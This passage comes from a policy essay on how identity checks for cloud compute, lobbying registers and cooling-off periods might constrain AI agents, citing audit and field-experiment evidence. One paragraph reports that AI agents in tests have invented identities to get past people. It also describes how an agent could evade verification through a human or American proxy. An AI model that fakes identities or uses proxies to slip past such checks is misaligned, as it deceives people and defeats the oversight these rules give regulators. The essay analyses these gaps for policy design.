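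No published study seems to have tested whether any of these rules keeps out the buyers it is meant to stop. The nearest evidence concerns firms that set up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of these firms around the world. International standards called for identity checks, but nearly half the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification. Cloud companies might do better because they can automate the check, but a rule alone doesn't ensure that firms carry it out.

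In tests, AI agents have sometimes invented identities to get past people, though practical barriers have led some to give up. An agent with a willing human proxy is harder to stop, because the proxy's documents are real. The American proposal would have required verification only for foreign customers, so an agent with an American proxy could have avoided it. But a verified name identifies someone who can be questioned and punished, and the Brazilian audits suggest that much of an audit's effect comes from fear of the law. Software projects such as matplotlib seek similar accountability by requiring a human to take responsibility for code.

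Identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. They also create a store of personal data that somebody could steal. Several VPN companies removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than keep the required customer records. A government could reduce these problems by checking only customers who buy a lot of compute, as long as cloud companies could spot a large purchase split among many small accounts.

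### Lobbying registers and cooling-off periods

The public register of American lobbyists and their clients could help indirectly by alerting opponents before officials decide, but no experiment seems to have measured how often this changes a decision. Unlike a cap or a second approval, the register doesn't directly change how many requests officials receive or how often they make mistakes.

It is easier to measure whether people comply with a rule than whether the rule works. GAO, Congress's auditor, checks a random sample of lobbying reports each year and has usually found that most lobbyists can document what they declare. But a sizeable minority of reports leave out lobbyists' past government jobs, which are among the facts a reader would most want to know.

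American law generally counts people as lobbyists for a client only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they spend working for that client. Lobbying time includes research and preparation for meetings. If an AI agent did that work, an employee who attended the meetings might stay below the threshold and not have to register. Congress could close this gap by counting what a company spends on lobbying software, though small charities would then have more forms to fill in.

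Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave office. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists earned less once a senator they had worked for left office, which suggests that lobbyists' contact with former colleagues in Congress is worth restricting. The finding doesn't show that one or two years is long enough. Former members can also advise lobbyists during the wait, as long as they don't contact Congress themselves.

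A cooling-off period would affect an AI agent only when it tried to hire someone with former colleagues in Congress, since the agent has none of its own. The burden would most likely fall on specialists who might work for the government for a few years but expect to return to industry. An office that licenses AI chips needs such people to check what companies tell it, and a long ban on their next job could make the office more dependent on the companies' own experts.
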